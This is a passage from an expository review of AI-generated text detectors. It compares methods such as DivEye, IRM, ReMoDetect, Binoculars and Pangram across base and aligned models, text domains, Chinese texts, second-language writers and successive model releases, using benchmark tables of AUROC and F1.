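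*Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, a detector that uses GPT-2 to compute each token's *surprisal*, its negative log-probability, and summarises the sequence in nine numbers. Four give the mean, variance, lopsidedness and frequency of extreme values. Two describe the change in surprisal from one token to the next, and three describe how that change varies. A small classifier trained on labelled texts then uses these numbers to decide whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

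The last five numbers measure how surprisal changes from word to word, which perplexity does not. A passage with surprisals of 2, 2, 2 and 2 has the same perplexity as one with 0.5, 3.5, 0.5 and 3.5, but only the second jumps between predictable and surprising words. Basani and Chen expect people to write with more such jumps than models do.

One study of how post-training affects detection used eight variants of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published versions from every stage of training. The study generated texts in various domains and with various sampling settings, trained one DivEye classifier on three-quarters of the texts from all eight variants together with human texts, and tested it on the remaining quarter. Accuracy was lowest for the base model, at 97.33%, and reached 100% for the variants trained with direct preference optimisation and for the reasoning variants.

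A classifier trained on base text can therefore detect it. Basani and Chen also conclude that alignment consistently makes text easier to detect, but the difference is small. Four errors in 150 texts would give an accuracy of 97.33%, and a difference between four errors and none could easily be due to chance.

The test was also easy because the classifier had trained on text generated in the same way by the same model. A detector facing an unknown source model has no such training data. DivEye did worse without it in Basani and Chen's tests on MAGE, a benchmark of texts by about 27 models from 2023 or earlier. It reached an AUROC of 0.97 on text by the base model GPT-J after training on GPT-J's output. On BLOOM-7B, a base model missing from its training data, it reached 0.86 and wrongly flagged a quarter of the human texts. Longformer, a classifier that learns from the words themselves, reached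 0.95 on unseen models in the same benchmark.

The probability-based detectors did much worse on these base models. On GPT-J's texts, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.69 and Fast-DetectGPT 0.59. In its original tests, however, Fast-DetectGPT averaged 0.989 on open models, most of them base models, when the source model itself did the scoring. Fast-DetectGPT can therefore detect base-model text, but it needs a scoring model that closely resembles the source model. This match matters less for aligned text, perhaps because chatbots from different companies write alike.

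Theory also suggests that text from base models will stay hard to detect. A base model is trained only to imitate text that people mostly wrote, so a perfect one would leave a detector nothing to find. Basani and Chen cite earlier work arguing that detection becomes harder, and perhaps impossible, as models approach this ideal. They also cite a reply that detection remains possible with several samples or good enough features. Improving a base model therefore makes its text harder to detect, whereas alignment moves a model's writing away from the ideal.

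Commercial detectors probably fail on base text mostly because their training data lacked it, since a classifier with only nine inputs could learn to recognise it. But the signal in base text is weaker than in aligned text and carries over less well to a new model. The difference between base and aligned models is also shrinking. *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged the base version of Qwen3-8B more often than any other base model in its test, possibly because the model's pretraining data included a lot of synthetic text.

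### Aligned models from different developers

Nearly all the machine text that schools and journals deal with comes from aligned models, and these are not equally easy to catch either. DetectRL has separate test sets for its four source models. Liu and colleagues measured these AUROCs, again with Llama-3.2-1B models for every detector except ReMoDetect:

| Detector | GPT-3.5-turbo | Claude-instant | PaLM-2-bison | Llama-2-70B |
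|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| ReMoDetect | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Binoculars | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Text from Claude-instant, Anthropic's small model of 2023, is the hardest to detect for every detector except IRM, which does about equally well on Claude-instant and PaLM-2. All the detectors catch Llama-2 text easily. Fast-DetectGPT's scores are low throughout, probably because Liu and colleagues gave it only the aligned model, but its 0.44 on Claude-instant is still far below its scores on the other three source models.

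The low log-likelihood figure means that the small Llama model often assigned Claude-instant's words probabilities nearly as low as those it assigned to human ones. IRM is less sensitive to this because most of the effect of unusual words cancels out of its score, and what remains was evidently about as large for Claude-instant as for the other source models. So Claude-instant seems to have written like a chatbot with an unusual vocabulary. This would explain why the detectors that depend more directly on predictability did badly, but not why ReMoDetect dropped to 0.82, which may be due to its training on ChatGPT's style.

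Liu and colleagues suggest that IRM works better when the source model and the scoring models share a developer. With the Llama pair, IRM did best on Llama-2. With a pair of Google's Gemma 2 models, it did best on Google's PaLM-2, at 0.89, compared with 0.87 on Llama-2. The effect looks real but small, and it cannot be the main reason Llama-2 is easy to detect. Even with the Gemma models, plain log-likelihood and Binoculars did best on Llama-2, so Llama-2's text was apparently just very predictable.

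DetectRL's test sets for the four source models seem to include altered texts as well as plain output. Log-likelihood reached 0.97 on the unaltered texts but averaged 0.80 over the four models. Some of the differences between the models may therefore reflect how much paraphrasing or typos made their text harder to detect.

Claude-instant's difficulty does not seem to be a lasting trait of Anthropic's models. ReMoDetect, which had trouble with Claude-instant, averaged 0.986 on Claude 3 Opus in its developers' tests. On the newer models in DivScore, the benchmark for specialised subjects, the differences between developers were also smaller:

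| Detector | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| ReMoDetect | >0.99 | 0.96 | >0.99 | 0.99 |
| Binoculars | >0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |

A model's developer is a poor guide to how detectable its text will be. The log-likelihood figures for the two DeepSeek models are 0.10 apart, while DeepSeek-R1's figure is within 0.03 of those for both OpenAI models.

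The detector matters as much as the source model. In the tests by Anand and colleagues, Pangram's accuracy in telling aligned-model text from human text was between 92% and 100% for all eight aligned models. Binoculars' accuracy ranged from 97.5% on Mistral to 59.4% on OLMo 3. If Binoculars flagged no human texts, an accuracy of 59.4% means that it caught only about 19% of OLMo 3's texts. The tests used a Binoculars threshold of 0.85, stricter than the 0.901 that Hans and colleagues recommend. A stricter threshold lowers the detection rate but would not by itself make it vary so much between models.

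Basani and Chen tested DivEye on five commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.0 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo. Its average AUROC over five kinds of text ranged only from 0.92 to 0.95 between models. The average over the models varied more by kind of text, from 0.85 on computer code to nearly 1.00 on essays, with 0.88 on Yelp reviews.

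## The DetectRL domain test: scientific abstracts, news, stories and reviews

DivEye's scores depended more on the kind of text than on the model that wrote it. DetectRL has a test set for each of its four domains and each source model, which allows the same comparison for other detectors. In tests by Liu and colleagues, ReMoDetect's AUROC differed by 0.17 between its best and worst domains and by 0.14 between its best and worst source models. Binoculars' AUROC varied more between source models (0.18) than between domains (0.08).

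Each domain set has 2,008 texts. The human-written ones are abstracts from the preprint server arXiv, news articles, stories from a Reddit forum for hobby writers, and Yelp reviews. The table gives the AUROC in each domain.

| Detector | Scoring models | Abstracts | News | Stories | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | Llama-3.2-1B pair | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| IRM | Gemma-2-2B pair | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
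| Binoculars | Llama-3.2-1B pair | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Binoculars | Gemma-2-2B pair | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ReMoDetect | its own reward model | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model, unmodified | none | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| Log-likelihood | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

ReMoDetect and Binoculars with the Llama pair both average 0.92, but ReMoDetect scores 0.06 higher on stories and 0.08 lower on news, so testing on only one of these domains would make one detector look better than the other.

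Like the source-model sets, the domain sets seem to include altered texts, so some of the differences between domains may arise because the alterations disguise some kinds of text more than others.

### Three explanations for the differences

One possible explanation is that human writing in some domains is formulaic. Abstracts and news follow strict conventions, so a scoring model gives much of their human prose a high probability, as it does machine text. The log-likelihood results fit this fairly well, since the method does worst on news, then abstracts, stories and reviews, with both the Llama and Gemma scoring models. The gap between the best and worst domains is 0.21 for log-likelihood with the Llama model, 0.08 for Binoculars with the Llama pair and under 0.02 for IRM, so it shrinks as the statistic cancels more of the text's general predictability. But the explanation does not account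 for news being harder than abstracts, whose form is at least as fixed. It also fails on Chinese legal documents, which are very formulaic but easy to classify.

The second explanation applies to reward models, which were trained mostly on chatbot answers and so have little basis for scoring a news report or an abstract. OpenAssistant's model is close to guessing on both, but this explanation doesn't account for its score of 0.95 on stories. How carefully the human text was edited may matter more. Scientists and journalists edit their work before publication, while hobby writers and Yelp reviewers mostly don't, so a model that gives polished text higher scores could separate machine text from the amateurs' writing but not from the professionals'. The results for the two GRM reward models only partly support this. Stories are the one domain where all three reward models score above 0.6, but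 the GRM models score 0.37 and 0.27 on reviews, which means they usually scored the human review higher.

Training ReMoDetect on the labelled answers in HC3 raised its AUROC by 0.34 on abstracts, 0.21 on news and 0.17 on reviews, but by only 0.03 on stories. These answers are explanations, which resemble abstracts more than news reports, and this may be why the AUROC rose less on news than on abstracts.

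Liu and colleagues offer the third explanation, which concerns IRM's slightly lower score on reviews. They suggest that positive reviews sound benign, so human ones earn a high reward and end up closer to machine text. But the difference between abstracts and reviews is only 0.015, which hardly needs explaining. The drop is large with the Gemma pair, but it also affects stories, which have no star rating. Machine-written positive reviews should also earn a higher reward, which would keep the two groups apart. Scoring positive and negative reviews separately would test the idea, but the published results don't separate them.

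None of the three explains why the Gemma pair fails only on stories and reviews. Both are informal and personal, and aligning Gemma may have changed the probability of such writing less evenly than aligning Llama did. Here too, the results depend on the scoring models, and an average over domains would have hidden the failure.

### Thresholds set in another domain

AUROC compares human and machine texts within one domain, so it misses a shift that moves all of a domain's scores up or down together. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector gives these scores:

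| Domain | Human texts | Machine texts |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | −6 to −2 | 1 to 3 |
| News | 0 to 3 | 5 to 8 |

The AUROC is 100% in both domains. But a threshold of −0.5, halfway between the scores of human and machine stories, flags every human news article. With equal numbers of human and machine articles, the F1 falls to 67%. A threshold of 4, halfway between the scores of human and machine news articles, misses every machine-written story, so the F1 on stories is zero.

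DetectRL's transfer test takes the best threshold from one domain and applies it to the others. The table compares the resulting average F1 with the F1 obtained when each domain has its own threshold. All the probability-based detectors use Llama-3.2-1B models.

| Detector | Own threshold | Threshold from other domains | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 93.8% | 90.2% | 3.5 |
| Binoculars | 85.6% | 85.1% | 0.6 |
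| ReMoDetect | 86.0% | 79.1% | 6.9 |
| OpenAssistant's reward model, unmodified | 65.0% | 56.7% | 8.3 |
| Log-likelihood | 73.5% | 72.3% | 1.2 |

The two reward models drop the most, as expected, since their training loss never compares answers to different questions. Binoculars hardly drops at all, probably because dividing by the cross-perplexity puts all kinds of text on roughly the same scale. IRM still has the highest F1 after the transfer. Its drop may come partly from its sensitivity to length, if text lengths differ between domains.

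F1 treats false positives and false negatives alike, although their consequences are very different. In the invented example, the threshold from stories leads to false accusations against journalists, while the one from news only lets machine-written stories through. An institution can at least control false accusations without any machine-written texts, because the false positive rate depends only on human writing. For example, a journal could set its threshold using abstracts it received before ChatGPT existed.

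### Specialised subjects

On DivScore, the benchmark for specialised subjects, the average F1 is 95.6% for IRM, 95.3% for ReMoDetect, 94.0% for Binoculars and 88.2% for log-likelihood. IRM and ReMoDetect also nearly tied in AUROC, at about 0.98. Liu and colleagues print 96.61% as IRM's average F1, but their figures for the four source models average 95.61%.

Specialised prose therefore does not seem hard to detect in itself. Log-likelihood's AUROC of 0.91 is higher than its AUROC in any of DetectRL's four domains, although the source models are newer. ReMoDetect's near tie with IRM may not hold at a strict threshold. In its developers' tests, ReMoDetect missed about a third of the machine-written biomedical answers at 1% FPR despite a high AUROC.

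Text from DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, was the hardest for both detectors to identify. ReMoDetect reached an F1 of 90.7% and IRM reached 93.7%.

### Trained classifiers on a second corpus

A change of domain can also make what a trained classifier has learned less useful. *Detecting the Machine*, a benchmark from March 2026, covers many classifiers trained on one of two corpora and tested on both. The first corpus, HC3, includes answers by ChatGPT. The second combines 15,000 questions and human answers from the Reddit forum for simple explanations with answers by Mistral-7B, a small open chat model. The researchers matched the length of human and machine answers to within 20%, which removes the easiest shortcut in HC3. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test corpus.

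| Classifier | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to Reddit | Reddit to Reddit | Reddit to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | >0.999 | 0.966 |
| BERT | 0.995 | 0.949 | 0.994 | 0.908 |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |
| Boosted decision trees, over 60 style features | >0.999 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| Random forest, 22 style features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |

BERT and DeBERTa-v3 are language models of the same general type as RoBERTa. The bottom two classifiers combine many decision trees and use measures such as average sentence length and the share of connecting words.

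The benchmark's summary gives the losses as 5 to 30 points of AUROC, but its tables range from 2.5 points for RoBERTa to 33 for the random forest. The trees with over 60 features matched RoBERTa on familiar text, but lost more than five times as much as RoBERTa did when trained on HC3 and tested on the other corpus. A near-perfect score on familiar text therefore doesn't show which classifier will do well on unfamiliar text.

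The change of domain was also fairly mild. The source model changed from ChatGPT to Mistral-7B, but most of the HC3 questions come from the same Reddit forum as the second corpus. RoBERTa's small drop in performance therefore mostly shows that it can recognise a new chatbot answering familiar kinds of questions. The ChatGPT detector could do this too, but it failed on stories.

The threshold problem appears here too. DeBERTa-v3, trained on HC3 and tested on the Reddit corpus, had an AUROC of 0.876 but classified only 57% of the answers correctly. It gave the human answers an average probability of 0.85 of being machine-written, so the usual threshold of 0.5 flagged most of them. RoBERTa had an AUROC of 0.974 but classified only 80% correctly.

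### Ten domains and thirty source models

El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection*, separate changes of domain from changes of source model. Of the machine texts in the MAGE benchmark, they kept only those that continue the first 30 words of a human text. They then added newer models, including Llama 4 Scout and GLM-5.2, for a total of 30 models from seven families. Their classifier learns a weight for each of 284 text features, such as parts of speech, emotional words and sentence structure, and compares the weighted sum with a threshold.

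The table gives averages over separate tests, each leaving out a different domain, model family or combination of the two. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for machine texts and human texts.

| Test | AUROC | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier for each domain | 0.986 | 0.90 |
| Domain missing from training | 0.964 | 0.80 |
| One classifier for each model family | 0.985 | 0.74 |
| Model family missing from training | 0.957 | 0.62 |
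| Both missing from training | 0.951 | 0.60 |

Leaving out a domain lowers the AUROC by only two points but the macro F1 by ten. As in DetectRL's transfer test, the classifier still ranks most texts in the right order, but the threshold is in the wrong place. The low F1 scores for model families probably exaggerate the effect of a new source model, because they are low even for families seen in training. This is most likely because one family supplies only part of the machine texts while the human texts stay the same, so human texts wrongly flagged as machine-written lower the score more.

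The averages combine very different results across domains. When a domain was left out of training, the classifier's macro F1 on that domain fell by 23 points for very short stories, by 20 for one of two news collections and by only 4 for the other, and it rose by one point for scientific writing. A label such as "news" therefore does not reliably indicate how hard a set of texts will be, and the difficulty of news in DetectRL may be specific to the articles in that benchmark.

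El Attar and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on all ten domains with four new domains and two new source models, GPT-4 and the much more recent GPT-5.6 Sol. The AUROCs were:

| New domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| News from CNN and the Daily Mail | >0.99 | 1.00 |
| Film reviews | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Biomedical research | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Conversational text | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| All four together | 0.92 | 0.84 |

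On the pooled texts of both models, Longformer, which learns directly from the words, had almost the same AUROC as the feature-based classifier (0.89 against 0.88) but a much lower macro F1 (0.70 against 0.81). On familiar domains, Longformer had scored higher, 0.91 against 0.83.

Most of the classifier's success came from three features that measure *lexical richness*: the share of distinct words in a text, the number of its words that occur only once in the whole collection, and the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Without these features, macro F1 on the new domains and models fell from 0.81 to 0.58. With only these three, it rose to 0.89, so the classifier had apparently used many of the other 281 features to learn patterns specific to its training data.

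This looks like the stable signal that detectors need, but it has two problems. The share of distinct words falls as a text gets longer, because common words repeat, so the feature may partly measure a difference in length between human and machine texts. Also, a teacher with a single essay cannot count the words that occur only once in a set of thousands of texts.

Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, are more pessimistic. Their classifiers, trained on 30 similar features, reached an F1 of 97% on one public benchmark and 80% on another, but did much worse on data from elsewhere. They used SHAP, which divides a classifier's output among its inputs, to see which features drove the decisions. These features differed markedly between the benchmarks, and those that worked best on familiar data were also the most sensitive to changes in domain, formatting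 and length.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to, because a feature can be stable across domains within one benchmark and still depend on how that benchmark was built. El Attar and colleagues produced all their machine texts by continuing a human opening. Pudasaini and colleagues used corpora built by different groups, one with human texts largely from fiction and the other with human texts from sources such as Wikipedia, Reddit and arXiv.

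### Chinese texts

Results on Chinese text help show whether the English pattern is general. In *C-ReD*, Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired human texts from five domains with texts by nine models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and ran the published detectors without further training. The table gives the average AUROC over the nine models.

| Detector | Film reviews | Exam essays | Questions and answers | News | Academic writing |
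|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMoDetect | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| LAPD | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.71 |

As in English, ReMoDetect does very well on reviews and worst on news. It does best on questions and answers, the format of its HC3 training data. LAPD, a zero-shot detector based on the statistical trace of alignment, performs more evenly across domains and has a higher average, 0.93 against 0.92. Several members of the C-ReD team also developed LAPD, so an independent test would be useful.

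Detectors scored lower on text from newer models. On texts by six models from 2026, including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Yang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 for ReMoDetect and 0.87 for Binoculars when the models continued a human-written opening. Median AUROC over the detectors was highest on legal documents in every setting, and generally lower on literature and news. Legal writing is highly formulaic, so formulaic human writing is not always hard to tell from machine text. Yang and colleagues suggest that fixed legal conventions make a model's mistakes more visible. The human court documents also contain case numbers and dates that a scoring model cannot predict, which may help probability-based detectors. The news result is not independent of C-ReD's, because both benchmarks draw their human articles from the same archive of 2005 to 2011.

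Yang and colleagues also trained a Chinese classifier on one domain at a time and tested it on the other four. Training on news gave the best average accuracy, 87.5%, and training on questions and answers gave 79.9%. Qing and colleagues, however, found that training on questions and answers often carried over to other domains better than training on film reviews. Most of the apparent conflict comes from law, which C-ReD does not include. The classifier trained on questions and answers classified only 61.8% of the legal texts correctly, so it averaged about 86% on the other three domains. All these accuracies are also optimistic, because Yang and colleagues picked the best threshold for each test using its own labels, and a misplaced threshold would lower them.

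### People writing in a second language

A detector's scores can shift with the group of writers as well as with the domain. People writing in a second language tend to use fewer different words and simpler sentences, which makes their prose more predictable. Concern about this began when early commercial detectors wrongly flagged about half or more of learners' English-test essays.

In later tests, Binoculars and Pangram made almost no errors on learners' essays. Pangram flagged none of 91 English-test essays, which is compatible with a true false positive rate of about 3%, and none of 3,907 school essays, which limits the rate to below 0.1%. Even before Pangram's developers searched for difficult examples, their classifier flagged learners' texts less often than Wikipedia articles, so learners' writing was not unusually hard for a classifier that had seen plenty of it. However, the company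 measured its own product, and a detector trained without learners' texts may still be unfair to learners.

Lexical richness, the feature that carries over best between domains, raises the same concern. Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT used a smaller vocabulary than people did. If that still holds for newer models, a classifier that treats a narrow vocabulary as evidence of machine writing could flag learners' writing too. El Attar and colleagues did not test their classifier on learners' essays.

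Second-language writers are now probably more likely to be flagged for using a chatbot to translate than for writing in English themselves. Many can draft in their first language and have a chatbot translate it, and detectors have already flagged peer reviews written this way. The ideas are the writer's but the English wording is the model's, so a detector may correctly flag the text and still lead to an unjust accusation.

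## Twenty-three model versions: detecting text from models newer than the detector

Even within one domain, a detector's accuracy can change from month to month because companies keep releasing new models. Most tests don't measure this, because they train and test the detector on texts from the same set of models and so never include a model released after its training. Nakajima and Mizuno instead put 23 model versions in order of release and measured how well a detector built before each release would have performed on that version's text.

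To keep the domain fixed, the study used only abstracts from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). It took 4,000 published between 2009 and 2018, 1,000 each from the health, life, physical and social sciences, and had every model version rewrite every abstract. Fourteen versions are OpenAI's (GPT-4 to GPT-5.6), four are Meta's and five are from Alibaba's Qwen series. The newest is Meta's small open model Muse-Glimmer, from August 2026. The study excludes Google's models, and it excludes Anthropic's because of that company's rules on the use of its output.

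The model rewrote each abstract by first condensing it into bullet points, then expanding those into a new abstract of at most 250 words without access to the original. The new abstract therefore reports the scientists' findings, probably mostly in the model's wording.

Nakajima and Mizuno built a detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, which is also the base of the ChatGPT detector, on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each. They tested it on 791 other papers and set its threshold so that it flagged 1% of a separate set of 5,000 human abstracts. They also converted quotation marks, dashes and subscripts to the same plain characters in all texts, so that the detector could not rely on typography. The training and test abstracts came from the same journal and the rewrites were made with the same prompt, which favours the detector.

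### Four maintenance scenarios

Nakajima and Mizuno simulated four ways of keeping a detector up to date. In all four, the training rewrites come from models made by the same company as the version being tested.

| Scenario | Training rewrites come from | Machine texts caught at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Current version | the version under test | median 99.9% |
| Past and current versions | the version under test and all earlier ones | median 99.3% |
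| Past versions only | all earlier versions | at least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions; 26.6% for GPT-5; 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Frozen | the company's oldest version in the study | from almost none to 86% for the latest versions, depending on the company |

"Past versions only" is the usual situation in practice, because people can use a new model on the day it comes out, but a detector's developers need time to collect its output and retrain. Each company's oldest version has no predecessor to train on, which leaves 20 of the 23 versions to test.

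The median over the 18 successful cases was 95.4%, so a detector usually works on the next release. When it fails, the drop is sudden. A detector trained on Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 caught 99.2% of the rewrites by Meta's next model, Llama 4. After Llama 4 was added to its training data, it caught 3.8% of the rewrites by Muse-Glimmer. Testing the detector on Llama 4 would not have predicted this failure.

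After the failure at GPT-5, training on GPT-5's rewrites brought detection back up to 85.5% for GPT-5.1. A detector trained only on GPT-4 did not recover, catching at most 0.6% of the rewrites by any OpenAI version from GPT-5 onward. Qwen changed much less over a similar period, and a detector trained only on Qwen2.5, from September 2024, still caught 86% of the rewrites by Qwen3.8, from August 2026.

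A more lenient threshold helps only partly. At 5% FPR, detectors trained on past versions caught 58% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14% of Muse-Glimmer's. Nakajima and Mizuno found the same collapse as with RoBERTa in a detector that uses no neural network and only counts which words occur in each sentence. It caught a median of 92.9% when trained on the version under test, but 4.4% for GPT-5 and 1.8% for Muse-Glimmer when trained on their predecessors.

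Detectors trained on newer models can also miss text from older ones. Those trained on the three versions of GPT-5.6 caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 41 of 104 pairs of versions from the same company, the detector trained on the later version caught fewer than half of the earlier version's rewrites. A journal that retrains only on the newest models could therefore start missing text from older ones. People still use those older models, and their text also appears in manuscripts written a year or two ago.

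### Vocabulary distance

Nakajima and Mizuno suspected that a detector carries over between two versions when both favour the same words. To test this, they pooled each version's rewrites, computed how often each word occurred, and compared the resulting word frequencies with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* (JSD):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ · Σ_w P(w) · log₂( P(w) / M(w) ) + ½ · Σ_w Q(w) · log₂( Q(w) / M(w) )

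Here P(w) and Q(w) are the shares of word w in the two versions' rewrites, and M is the average of P and Q. The JSD is 0 if the two versions use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Suppose two versions use only the words "show" and "reveal", and one writes "show" 80% of the time and the other 20%. M gives each word 50%, and the JSD is 0.8 × log₂ 1.6 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.4 = 0.28.

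For all 253 pairs of versions, the researchers compared this distance with the average share of one version's rewrites that a detector trained on the other caught. The rank correlation was −0.85, so detection tended to be worse when the vocabularies were further apart. The correlation was −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. It was still −0.80 after adjustment for the time between releases, the company and the length of the rewrites. GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had the vocabularies furthest from those of their nearest predecessors.

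The distance between two models' texts depends more on when the models were released than on which company made them. A detector trained on GPT-4o from November 2024 caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, a Meta model from about the same time. In 2026, Desai and colleagues also had frontier models guess which company's model had written a text, and found a similar resemblance across companies. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but usually mistook the Chinese model Kimi K3 for Claude and Qwen3.8 models for GPT. Desai and colleagues suggest that some developers may have trained their models on the output of other companies' models. If so, a detector trained on the leading models' text may also catch many of the models that imitate them.

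Nakajima and Mizuno propose the vocabulary distance as an early warning that a detector needs rechecking after a new release, because computing it takes only a sample of the new model's rewrites. But anyone with that sample can run the detector on it and count the misses directly. The distance is more useful as an explanation. It suggests that these detectors learn the words a group of models prefers and fail when a developer changes those preferences. A correlation can't prove this, but the word-counting detector's collapse at the same two versions makes it more plausible.

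### One detector per version, or one for all

Nakajima and Mizuno tried two ways an institution could use rewrites from all 23 versions. It could run 23 specialised detectors and flag an abstract if any of them does, or train one detector on a mixture of the rewrites.

| Screen | Human abstracts flagged | Median TPR over the versions | Muse-Glimmer rewrites missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own 1% threshold | 11.9% | 100% | 1.4% |
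| 23 detectors with one joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 16.4% |
| One detector trained on the mixture | 0.8% | 97.2% | 33.8% |

Each of the 23 detectors wrongly flags 1% of human abstracts. If their errors were independent, at least one detector would flag 1 − 0.99²³ = 21% of human abstracts. The actual rate is lower, at 11.9%, because the detectors flag some of the same abstracts, but a journal using all 23 would still wrongly accuse about one honest author in eight.

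The joint threshold removes most of these false flags. It converts every detector's score into a percentile among human abstracts, takes the highest of the 23 percentiles, and flags a text only if this maximum is higher than for 99% of human abstracts. Each detector therefore needs a much higher score to flag a text. If the detectors' errors were independent, each would have to run at an FPR of about 0.04%. This stricter threshold barely reduces detection for most versions, because their rewrites are easy for their own detector to recognize, but it reduces detection more for Muse-Glimmer, whose rewrites are harder to recognize.

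The mixture detector had the same number of training texts as each specialised one, so only about 140 of them were Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. That scarcity does not seem to be the main problem, because a detector trained on all the available rewrites still missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's. Its results also became unstable, with misses ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the researchers had split the papers. They did not adjust the training procedure to the larger set, and RoBERTa is a small model by current standards, so a company with more data and a larger model may well do better.

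The detector that caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites was trained only on Meta's own earlier models. A mixture detector trained on all 22 earlier versions, from all three companies, caught 42.5%, and a detector trained on Muse-Glimmer itself caught 97.4%. Training on one company's models therefore explains less than half of the shortfall. For GPT-5, adding the other companies' texts made almost no difference. A detector trained on the 11 versions released before it caught 26.7%, practically the same as one trained on OpenAI's earlier versions alone.

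### Pangram and the public detectors on the same abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno also tested version 3.3.2 of Pangram, the commercial classifier trained on a far larger and more varied collection, on 400 rewrites per model version and 5,000 human abstracts. Pangram labelled one human abstract as AI-generated and the rest as human, an FPR of 0.02%. It missed about 32% of the rewrites overall, even though the label "AI-assisted" counted as a catch. The miss rate was 6.5% for GPT-5 and 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer.

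Detectors trained on GPT-5's predecessors had failed on its text, yet Pangram detected GPT-5 more easily than any other version. Timing probably explains this, since Pangram 3.3.2 appeared in May 2026, nine months after GPT-5 and three months before Muse-Glimmer. Its developers could have trained it on GPT-5's output but not on Muse-Glimmer's. Across all 23 versions, however, the miss rate was not significantly related to release date, so newness can't explain all the misses. Pangram also missed more of the rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%), although only 40 of the 400 papers were from the health sciences.

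In a second test, Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026, *Hitting a Moving Target*) observed the delay when OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. They ran an earlier version of Pangram on scientific abstracts written by GPT-5.4, and it labelled only 34% of them as AI-written or AI-assisted, though it was nearly perfect on older models. The May update greatly improved its detection of GPT-5.4. Pangram's own test at the time had found 99.5% detection for GPT-5.4. Ren and colleagues don't know why the results differ, but mention text length and their choice of prompt and domain as possible reasons.

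Four free detectors did far worse than Pangram on the PNAS rewrites. Two are trained classifiers: the detector OpenAI built in 2019 to recognise GPT-2 text, and RADAR, which was trained on output from the open chat model Vicuna. The other two are Fast-DetectGPT, with GPT-Neo 2.7B as its only model, and Binoculars, with its usual Falcon pair. At 1% FPR, all four missed more than two-thirds of every version's rewrites, and the OpenAI detector caught at most 1.7% of any version's. The table shows the shares the other three caught for some of the versions.

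| Source model | RADAR | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 3.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 2.9% | 8.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | <0.1% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 17.0% | 20.2% | 30.3% |
| Muse-Glimmer (August 2026) | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5 (September 2024) | 9.1% | 19.8% | 26.5% |
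| Qwen3.8 (August 2026) | 0.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% |

The newness of the models cannot fully explain the missed detections, because the free detectors also missed nearly everything by GPT-4, the oldest version in the study. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars had already performed poorly on reworded abstracts in earlier tests. The strict threshold isn't the main cause either, because the detectors barely separated the two groups at any threshold. The median AUROC over the versions was 0.67 for Binoculars, 0.65 for Fast-DetectGPT, 0.60 for RADAR and 0.55 for the OpenAI detector.

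Nakajima and Mizuno did not include a reward-based detector, and there is little evidence on how well these detectors work on recent models. The Chinese benchmark by Yang and colleagues, which included six models from 2026, seems to be the only published test of ReMoDetect on models that new. There appears to be no such test of IRM. The newest source models in Liu and colleagues' own tests, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025.

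### One journal and one way of using a model

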